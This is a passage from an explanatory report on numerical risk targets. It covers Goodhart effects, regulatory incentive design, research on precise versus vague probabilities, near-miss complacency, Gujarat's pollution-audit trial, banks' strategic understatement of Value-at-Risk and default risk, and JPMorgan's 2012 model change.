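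Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary risks, an error might just as well have made the risk look too high. But when the calculated probability is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total. They don't think this makes risk analysis hopeless, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument is wrong. If the plant had two such arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, both would be flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk would return to about one in a million. If the arguments shared a tenth of their possible flaws, the total would be about two in a million.

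The weakest part of the formula is the risk if the argument is wrong. If that value is one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the total in the example is barely above the reported one in a million. Such a low value can be plausible, because an error in a proof that black holes are harmless would not make it likely that a collider produces dangerous ones. Analysts can therefore choose a convenient value here too, and a company that wants a low total will prefer a low value. But analysts who use the formula at least have to state their assumption, so other people can argue with it.

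### Goodhart effects

Economists and AI researchers often group these problems under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

In a regressional Goodhart effect, choosing cases with good scores also selects for errors that improved those scores. Suppose that a typical plant has a risk of 3 in 10,000, and that true risks vary between plants as much as estimates vary around the truth. If a plant's single honest estimate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, there is a 75% chance that its true risk is over the limit, and the true risk is as likely to be above 1.7 in 10,000 as below it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the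 easiest kind of Goodhart effect to correct, because a regulator who knows both spreads can use Bayes' rule to adjust the estimate upward. The adjustment will be too small if the company has secretly discarded four higher estimates.

An extremal effect appears when the measure moves outside the range where people have checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Risk estimates have the same weakness at very low values. When a machine fails once in 100 uses, engineers may know most of the causes. As they remove those causes, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from causes the analysis left out, and the estimate becomes a poorer guide to the total risk. Experience with estimates near one in 100 is therefore little help in judging an estimate of one in a million.

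Causal effects occur when someone changes the measure, or something that influences it, without improving what people care about. The clearest example is a teacher who alters pupils' grades. NASA's proposal to stop counting cracked turbine blades as failures would have improved the engines' record in much the same way.

Adversarial effects require a second party with its own aims. The standard example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. A more realistic case is a company that picks the lowest of five risk estimates. It takes advantage of the same random errors as in the regressional effect, but deliberately searches for them. More data will shrink random errors, but it may also give a determined company more analyses to choose from. Adversarial effects are the most worrying kind for a risk target, and AI developers who assess their own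 models under commercial pressure have the opportunity to select low estimates in this way.

How much damage this does depends on how large the errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. When they are common enough, optimizing the measure harder can stop helping the true goal or even harm it. If all estimates are wrong by a factor of two or three, a company that picks the design with the lowest estimated risk will still usually get one of the safer designs. But if a few analyses have missed a whole hazard, the design with the lowest estimate may well have a hazard that its analysis missed.

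### When a target encourages honest estimates

Honest reporting is easiest to enforce when outcomes are frequent enough to check estimates against. Banks that use models to measure trading risk report a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only one day in 100, or two or three times a year. A bank whose losses exceed that figure 12 times in a year almost certainly has a bad model, and the supervisor can raise its capital requirement without waiting for it to fail. Even so, Sizova judges the existing penalties too weak to make banks report truthfully.

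Data like this will never exist for catastrophes, but it can for some of their causes. The hospital can test its backup generator without waiting for blackouts, and 150 successful starts in a row would show with 95% confidence that the generator fails less than one time in 50. A regulator could require companies to forecast such component failures and near misses, and then check the forecasts every year. This would test only the parts of the analysis that concern frequent events, and a company could forecast those events perfectly but still be wrong about how they combine.

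Independent estimators prevent the company from choosing among estimates. In the chemical plant example, the chance of wrongly passing falls from 61% to 4% when the regulator sees all five analyses and takes the middle one. This works only if the company cannot commission trial analyses in private and then hire whoever gave the lowest figure. The analysts must also make different mistakes, which is hard to arrange. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but much less than if they had failed independently, partly because inputs that are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for the others. Risk analysts may likewise all underestimate the same unfamiliar hazard.

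Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, suggest a way to use what companies know about their own systems. A company pays a fee to enter the market, and its test results determine how much it may earn. The regulator sets the terms so that a company should expect a profit if its system complies and a loss if it doesn't. Companies that know their systems don't comply then have a reason to stay out, even though they might pass a single test by luck.

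They prove that a rule can achieve this perfectly only if the set of failing results includes its own boundary and every random mixture of two failing systems also fails. Checklists often break the second condition. For example, a rule might require a chatbot to refuse at least 90% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 90% of those about hacking. One model refuses 99% and 85%, another refuses 85% and 99%, and both fail. A company that sends each request to one of the two at random will refuse 92% of each kind and pass, without having improved either model. The regulator can prohibit all such mixtures, but then it will also exclude some systems that really satisfy both requirements.

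The size of the reward at the limit matters too. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes managers at a heavy-equipment maker who shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses. Finishing the machines there cost the company more than the early sales were worth. Jensen proposes paying managers the same amount for each extra unit of performance, with no additional reward for reaching the target.

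The same reasoning applies to a license worth $100 million that requires an estimated risk of no more than 1 in 10,000. A company with an estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 can gain the full $100 million by lowering its estimate by 0.1 in 10,000. If it instead paid a fee of $10 million for each 1 in 10,000 of estimated risk, the same change would save it $1 million, which may not be worth the trouble of defending a doubtful analysis.

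A fee based on a company's own risk estimate gives the company a reason to underestimate, because every reduction in the estimate saves money. Jensen's stronger claim, that straight-line pay leaves no incentive to lie, therefore can't be true of such a fee. A gradual fee spreads the temptation out and makes it weaker at the limit, but the regulator still needs to check the estimate against audits or outcomes. Keeping the fee low would weaken the temptation further, as in Colliard's model, but it would also give companies less reason to make their plants safer.

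A fee would also let a rich company keep operating at a level of risk that nobody should accept. Koessler and colleagues describe how a regulator could set several thresholds instead of one. A company that crossed a lower threshold might have to notify its board or the regulator, or run more tests, and only crossing the highest would stop the work. A company just above a lower threshold would then have less to gain from a favorable analysis, but at the highest threshold it would have as much reason as ever to seek one.

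## Experiments on precise figures, near misses and paid auditors

Arithmetic can show that a company would profit from a low risk estimate, but not whether people distort their figures or trust exact ones too much. The experimental evidence is clearest on gaming, because a trial in India found auditors reporting false passes and then greatly reduced the number of false passes. The results on false precision are mixed. The evidence on complacency is indirect, because the experiments concern near misses and not official targets.

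### Exact answers and trust

People often take an exact number as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in two experiments, described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more trust from clients* (2013). In the first, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and estimated how confident each answerer had been. Some answers were exact, such as 2,611 miles, and others were round, such as 2,600 miles. The students thought the people who gave exact answers were more confident. In the second, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. They saw an audience's suggestions, such as $60 or $63, and chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those whose suggestions had been more exact.

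Neither experiment involved probabilities, and a wrong guess about a price does little harm. The students' inference was fairly sensible, since someone who says 2,611 miles has usually looked it up. It is a mistake when the speaker has no basis for the last two digits. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could use false precision to create an illusion of expertise.

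In *The power of precise numbers*, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) attribute the effect to the ordinary rules of conversation, which lead listeners to assume that a speaker gives only as much detail as is relevant and justified. They found that an exact price such as $29.75 influenced people's own estimates more than a round one such as $30, but only if it was relevant to the task and came from a human communicator. A company's risk report meets both conditions, so its readers will probably assume the company can justify every digit.

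Later research suggests that numbers don't always make a forecaster more credible. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared forecasts in numbers with forecasts in words. When forecasters had given an event a low probability, people found those who used numbers more credible if the event happened, as earlier research had reported, but found those who used words more credible if it didn't. For high-probability forecasts the difference disappeared. Most catastrophes that a company describes as unlikely will not happen, so giving a number may usually gain the company no credibility.

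Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite studies in which people preferred overconfident advisers to advisers with a realistic sense of their own accuracy, at least when nobody could easily check who had been right. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a 2022 review, showing confidence backfires once people learn how accurate the adviser was. Nobody can get that feedback on a claim that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening this year, so an overconfident estimate of a rare risk can stay credible for a long time.

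The same review also describes an opposite effect, in which people may find an exact probability less credible because they think nobody could have calculated it. An approximate one, such as a 60–80% chance, can avoid that problem. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) also found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than very confident ones, except when the situation was highly certain.

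### Showing a range

If exact figures can mislead, the obvious remedy is to publish a range. Officials sometimes resist this because they fear that admitting uncertainty will reduce public trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, including one on the BBC News website and a preregistered replication with a national sample. Trust fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, a numerical range makes people less confident in the number, as it should, but doesn't make them lose trust in its source.

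*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test during the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in several countries. Again, giving a range at most slightly lowered trust in the figure and did not affect trust in the source. People seem to respond to advice in a similar way. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes studies in which people predicted the results of sports games with the help of advisers. They liked confident advisers but did not mind if the advice itself was uncertain.

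So a company or regulator probably risks little by giving a range for an ordinary statistic. A catastrophe estimate may be different because its range can be enormous. Readers can still learn most of what they want to know from a figure that could be off by a few percent, but before Challenger, an honest range for the risk of losing a shuttle might have run from one in ten to one in 1,000. Readers could reasonably conclude from such a range that the analysts did not know whether the shuttle was safe.

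These experiments also measured trust, but false precision matters mainly because it could lead to bad decisions. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested decisions directly in survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more interested in gathering further information. Critics of numerical probabilities would expect exact figures to make them too willing to act. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate. Numbers may therefore distort the judgment of the people who produce a risk estimate more than that of the people who read it. However, a survey answer is not a real decision to launch or attack, and the participants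 had no license or budget at stake.

### What "a fair chance" means

Vague words can also mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that the written report to President Kennedy said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would understand this as "not too good". Kennedy thought the odds were favorable and approved the invasion, which failed at the Bay of Pigs.

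Intelligence agencies have since tried to define their terms, but their definitions differ. "Remote" covers everything up to 14% on one official American scale, which has seven equal steps, but only 1–5% on another. Friedman and colleagues add that nobody can reliably tell whether an analyst's "high confidence" means something closer to 70% or to 90%.

Even a shared definition would not help much with rare disasters. On the scale with equal steps, NASA's engineers and managers would both have called the risk of losing a shuttle "remote", and readers of their reports would not have seen that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000.

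### What a forecast loses when it is rounded

Critics of exact probabilities often argue that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in a subject as complicated as world politics. Friedman and colleagues tested this claim with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 volunteer forecasters gave numerical probabilities on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

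Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then rounded every forecast as if the forecaster had used words instead of numbers. To imitate "low", "medium" and "high", for instance, they divided the scale into thirds and replaced every forecast above 67% with 83.3%, the middle of the top third.

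If a forecaster gives a 95% chance to each of a large group of events, and 95% of them happen, the average Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. Rounding all these forecasts to 83.3% discards accurate information and raises the average to about 0.061, which is 29% worse. If the forecaster had been overconfident and only 83% of the events had happened, rounding would have improved the score.

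The table gives the median increase in error for several groups. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Very coarse language made everyone's forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most, partly because their errors were so small to begin with. The seven official terms did much less harm. Most forecasters lost under 1%, so an analyst who uses well-defined words gives up little accuracy. But the method probably understates the harm from words in practice, because it assumes that every reader knows exactly which range each word covers, which Kennedy did not.

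The results don't justify decimal places either. On average, the superforecasters' estimates became detectably less accurate when Friedman and colleagues rounded them to fewer than about 11 levels. Eleven levels are about nine percentage points apart. That is finer than "likely" and "unlikely", but much coarser than a stated risk of 3.42%.

Skill at making these distinctions did not depend much on education or mathematical ability. Forecasters randomly assigned to an hour of training, or to a team, could make finer distinctions than the others. People who answered more questions also seemed to do better, although this may be partly a statistical effect, since small losses are easier to detect with more forecasts.

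Exact figures can also make information harder to use. In an experiment reported in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022), people read news stories with either exact or round numbers. Those who saw round numbers later came closer to the exact values than those who had seen the exact values. A regulator may therefore want the unrounded estimate for its own analysis and a rounded one for the public.

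### Why rare catastrophes are different

The tournament was a good setting for learning to make fine distinctions. Every question had a clear answer, forecasters made predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and they could revise them as news came in. Someone who said 80% too often would soon have a record showing it, but a person estimating the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe or a reactor meltdown may never get one.

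The results near 0% and 100% are also less encouraging. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme estimates to the middle of a range improved the median score by 0.5%, although it made the average score worse. Under a different scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Ordinary forecasters were evidently overconfident at the ends of the scale, which is where estimates of rare disasters fall. Superforecasters, however, still lost accuracy when their extreme estimates were rounded.

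But even the superforecasters' results don't show whether forecasters can distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues considered has steps of one percentage point, so both figures round to zero. Brier scores would hardly differ between the two anyway. If a shuttle flight really has a one-in-100 chance of disaster, an analyst who says one in 100 will have an average score of 0.0099. An analyst who says one in 100,000 will do only 1% worse, despite being wrong by a factor of 1,000. It would take a great many flights to detect such a small difference.

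The tournament therefore supports asking for numbers on fairly common events, such as equipment failures or attempted break-ins. Its forecasts can't show whether anyone can put an accurate number on a rare catastrophe.

### Lucky escapes that look like successes

NASA's tolerance of O-ring erosion suggests that people can get used to danger when nothing terrible happens. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, tested this with students and NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version they read. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure. The NASA personnel did this too, although their agency had lost two shuttles after ignoring warnings.

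In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt the danger was lower and chose the riskier option more often.

This reaction is partly reasonable, since surviving a danger is weak evidence that it is small. But even 24 safe shuttle flights did little to settle whether NASA's managers or its engineers were right about the risk, so one lucky escape should rarely change a decision.

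Both groups had access to the failure data, so the data can't explain why one group took more risks. Participants could see the statistics and still feel safer because somebody had been lucky, which suggests that publishing a risk estimate may not keep everyone alert.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. They found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger afterward and took more risks, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern was similar for hurricane evacuations, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

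Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 and struck North Carolina. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the researchers looked for signs that people had stopped taking warnings seriously and found none.

Airlines seem to learn from some near misses but not others. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) summarizes a study of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley. Airlines improved after a near miss if it was of a recognized kind that they knew had caused accidents. They might learn nothing from a near miss that did not seem dangerous. O-ring erosion was a familiar problem before Challenger, but it had never destroyed a shuttle, so an airline might have overlooked a problem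 like it too.

All of these studies concern near misses. None of the participants learned that a mission or a company had met an official risk target, so the results can't show that targets make people complacent. Meeting a target could have a similar effect, because it also suggests that all is well. But a company that meets a target by making its equipment safer has good reason to worry less. A direct test would give two groups of inspectors the same risk estimate for the same plant and tell only one group that the estimate was below the legal limit. If that group investigated fewer problems, the target would be the likely cause.

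### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best experimental evidence on gaming comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor caught filing false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor, but the regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly used them.

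Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year trial with 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random for a new system, and the others kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20%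 of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, measured against these repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the limit, with 73% of all plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat readings, 59% of the plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that range.

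The auditors in Gujarat must have invented or altered figures, because the repeat readings did not show the same cluster of results just below the limit. Such a cluster can arise innocently if factories save money by cleaning up just enough to comply, but then the repeat readings would have shown it too. The auditors apparently chose values that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Across all the pollutants, about 56% of readings under the old system met the legal standard, but auditors reported that about 85% did. Roughly two thirds of the violations therefore passed as compliant. The new system cut the gap between reported and real compliance from 29 percentage points to about five, so only about one violation in seven still passed. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

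Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where factories could no longer choose them, pay them or stop hiring them. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked by attracting more honest auditors.

### Did the factories get cleaner?

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured emissions again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. A standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants, and in Gujarat they varied widely. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, a drop of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30.

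Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated improvement. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reason to think those readings were real, because the same plants had poor records.

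The share of readings that met the legal standard rose by only about three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up the most, but many were still over the limit. This is probably because factories seem to have responded to the penalties they expected rather than to the legal limit. When the regulator found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of its actions were severe, such as threatening to close a plant or cutting off its electricity. Above ten times the limit, more than 70% were.

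The trial can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of it as a package. But reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with the auditors.

### From pollution readings to risk estimates

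Gaming has more direct experimental support than false precision or complacency, because the trial compared auditors' reports with the true pollution levels. But the trial's legal limits applied to pollution that could be measured, so a second engineer could find out within days whether the first had reported it honestly. A second analyst checking a plant's yearly risk of explosion can only produce another estimate, so repeat checks would work better for measurable inputs, such as how often a backup generator starts.

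Credit ratings are closer to risk estimates, since they grade the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison was not an experiment, but it suggests that the problem in Gujarat is not limited to pollution audits. An AI developer that chose and paid the outside reviewer of its risk report would create the same conflict of interest.

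The trial does not show that regulators should avoid numbers. Every plant faced numerical limits under both systems, so the limits alone can't explain why auditors reported so much less honestly under one of them. The numbers also made it possible to catch the auditors, because the colleges could take the same measurements and compare the results.

Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) compared numbers with words and found that people slanted words more. In one study, members of the public told other people how likely certain events were. In another, academic researchers described their findings to policymakers. An incentive to persuade made senders 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to choose words over numbers, and the people who received the messages were persuaded. A company that wants a risk to look small might therefore welcome a rule that lets it write "unlikely" instead of a figure.

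## Bank risk reports and Chinese limits on accidental deaths

The auditors in Gujarat reported pollution, which a second engineer could measure again. Large banks report something closer to a catastrophe estimate, the size of a loss they expect to be rare. They find out every evening whether they lost more than that, so researchers can check their estimates against thousands of days of results. No other industry in this debate has such a record. China's limits on accidental deaths are a useful comparison because they applied to a count of actual deaths and involved no risk estimate.

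### Value-at-Risk

Banks trade shares, bonds, currencies and other assets whose prices change daily. A bank's Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the daily trading loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1 trading day in 100. Each day with a larger loss is a breach. If VaR is $50 million, a loss of $51 million and a loss of $5 billion both count as one breach, so VaR does not show how large the worst losses could be.

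The Basel rules set the capital for trading losses using a ten-day VaR, which banks usually estimate by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of 10, or about 3.16. Banks then multiply the recent average of the ten-day figure by at least three. A one-day VaR averaging $50 million therefore requires at least $474 million of capital.

The multiplier depends on the number of breaches in the past year. With four or fewer, it stays at 3. With five to nine, it rises to between 3 and 4, and the bank has to convince its supervisor that the model is sound. With ten or more, it is 4, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using its model. If breaches are independent, a bank with an accurate model has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches in a year, but less than one chance in 3,000 of ten or more.

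Suppose the bank reports $40 million when its true VaR is $50 million. It now needs only $379 million of capital. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have a breach on about 3 days in 100, and the chance of at least five in a year is about 90%, so the back-test will probably detect even this modest understatement. But the penalty is small. If the bank keeps reporting $40 million and its multiplier rises all the way to 4, it needs $506 million, which is $32 million more than if it had reported $50 million from the start. The bank also gets the saving before the penalty, which makes the penalty easier to accept.

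### Breaches at 16 large banks

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses VaR figures and breaches from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. Its main sample covers 497 bank-quarters (one bank in one quarter) between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate model should average about 0.63 breaches per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54, so they look honest and even slightly cautious.

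But the average combines calm years with the financial crisis. The banks had only 0.09 breaches a quarter from 2002 to 2006 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. From 2007 to 2009, they had 1.52, more than twice the expected number. The errors roughly canceled out in the average because the banks' risk estimates were too high in the calm years and too low in the crisis, when they needed the capital.

The crisis figure alone isn't evidence of gaming, because prices moved far more than in the years the banks' models used. Begley and colleagues therefore looked at which banks had the breaches. A bank whose equity (shareholders' money) is a small share of its assets has more to gain from a low VaR, because it finds new capital harder to raise. When that share was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more breaches during the quarter, more than twice the average for the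 whole sample. Begley and colleagues estimate this corresponds to understating VaR by about 20%.

Riskier trading alone would not explain this result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR and still have a breach on only 1 day in 100. The researchers also used each bank's own average as a baseline, which removes lasting differences in modeling skill, and allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. The link between low equity and breaches was more than twice as strong at banks with large trading operations, and almost twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one standard deviation drop in equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches.

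One possible innocent explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, so they lost equity and their models failed at the same time. To test this, Begley and colleagues compared banks near the point at which penalties begin. A bank with four breaches in three quarters can expect about one more in the next quarter, which would take it to five and bring extra scrutiny. It therefore has little to gain from being cautious, while a bank with three breaches can still hope to avoid the penalty. The two banks have different incentives even though their models should be of similar quality.

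Among banks with two to seven breaches in the past three quarters, those above the line averaged 2.48 breaches in the next quarter and those below it averaged 0.50. The researchers found no meaningful effect when they repeated the analysis with the line in other places.

This test is clever, but only 24 of its observations were above the line and below the level for the maximum penalty. Banks with more past breaches may also have worse models, which would keep producing breaches even if the banks weren't understating risk on purpose. When Begley and colleagues left out the crisis and kept their controls for each bank and quarter, they could no longer distinguish the equity effect from zero. The evidence that banks understated their risk is therefore good for the crisis but weak for ordinary years, when they had less to gain.

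### Permitted methods with lower results

A bank can report a lower VaR without falsifying anything. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines three choices that the rules leave to banks, using the methods that 17 large banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019.

Banks can choose how to simulate losses. Historical simulation applies past price changes to the bank's present holdings. Monte Carlo simulation generates many random price changes from a statistical model, so it can include combinations that have never happened. Monte Carlo gave risk estimates about 10% higher than historical simulation. Banks can also either model a ten-day loss directly or scale up a one-day figure, and scaling up gave estimates about 13% higher. The amount of past data mattered most. Banks must use at least one year, but if that year was calm, the data include no crash. Banks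 that used more than one year reported about 50% more risk.

Banks with little equity were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices, and tended to avoid Monte Carlo and longer histories. But they were also less likely to model the ten-day loss directly, even though doing so gave lower estimates, so the pattern does not hold for all three choices. A bank may also prefer historical simulation because it is simpler and easier to explain. However, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026) report in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, a later version of the study, that banks with the more lenient simulation method reported lower risk but had higher actual market risk, which convenience alone would not obviously explain.

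Outside volatile periods, the lower estimates were not breached often, so a bank could use a lenient method for years without a penalty. Begley and colleagues likewise found few breaches in calm years. Mariathasan and colleagues also note that banks' methods have become more alike. This makes an unusually lenient model easier to notice, but many banks may overlook the same danger.

### Two estimates for the same borrower

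Most bank lending has no daily check, because a loan may take years to go wrong. Since 2007, the Basel rules have let large banks estimate each borrower's probability of default within a year. A lower estimate reduces the capital that the bank must hold.

Germany introduced these rules in stages. Supervisors had to approve a bank's model for each group of loans, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this overlap to study firms that had borrowed from two banks, where only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default in the coming year, but the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

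The interest rates suggest that the banks knew the loans were riskier than they reported. Across all the loans, banks reported lower risk for those under the new rules but charged higher rates on them, and their losses on them tended to be higher too. Behn and colleagues calculate that if banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Banks that were short of capital understated risk more. The understatement was also larger for the safest borrowers, because a small reduction in a low probability of default saves a lot of capital.

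The problem was mostly in new loans. In 2009, banks underestimated the risk on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more than on loans made in the year before it. In 2010 the difference was about one percentage point. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply to them, so a supervisor who searched the files for altered figures would have missed the problem.

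Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law. Once the estimates affected capital, banks had less reason to make their models capture bad news. A loan officer who distrusted a borrower, for example, might not record that impression. The researchers think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion deliberately, though they accept that others are possible. They also found worse results under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

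### JPMorgan's new model

In 2012 traders in the London office of JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the losses in detail, drawing on interviews, recorded calls and about 90,000 documents. The traders worked for the Chief Investment Office, which managed the bank's excess deposits. The bank set its own limits on their value at risk (VaR), measured as the loss it expected to exceed on 5 days in 100. It did not need its regulator's approval to change a model used only for internal limits.

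The investment office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the whole bank's was $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the traders' purchases took both above their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. Bank policy required a unit that exceeded its limit to reduce its positions immediately unless managers approved an exception. Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. Meanwhile, the investment office pressed for approval of a new VaR model.

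The new model took effect on 27 January and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach even though the positions were the same. Someone had recommended cutting the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. The traders then bought far more, and their portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later, measured by the net face value of the contracts. By 6 April the office's VaR was $68 million under the new model, well within its limit, but it would have been $192 million under the old one.

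The bank had a legitimate reason to replace the old model. Daily losses should have exceeded that model's limit about a dozen times a year, but the new model's designer told the subcommittee that they had not done so once in the previous year. If the old model were accurate and each day's result independent, the chance of that would be less than one in 300,000. The old model's estimates had evidently been too high for that year's markets.

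But the traders' manager also wanted to lower the office's capital requirement. In December 2011 he sent his boss a plan to reduce the total on which it was based by $13 billion, including $7 billion from changing models. He also pressed the designer, who had never built a VaR model before, to finish quickly. The bank's reviewers found problems but approved the model on the understanding that the office would fix them, which it never did. The designer entered data into spreadsheets by hand, and a calculation error probably halved one of the model's measures of how much prices varied. The model cut the office's VaR by 50%, and the designer appeared surprised when investigators told him this.

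Another warning came from an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad conditions, which had reached $6.3 billion by late February. The office's senior market risk officer told the traders' manager that the new results looked "like garbage". The portfolio later lost very close to that amount, though this was partly a coincidence, because the estimate described a worst case and was not a forecast.

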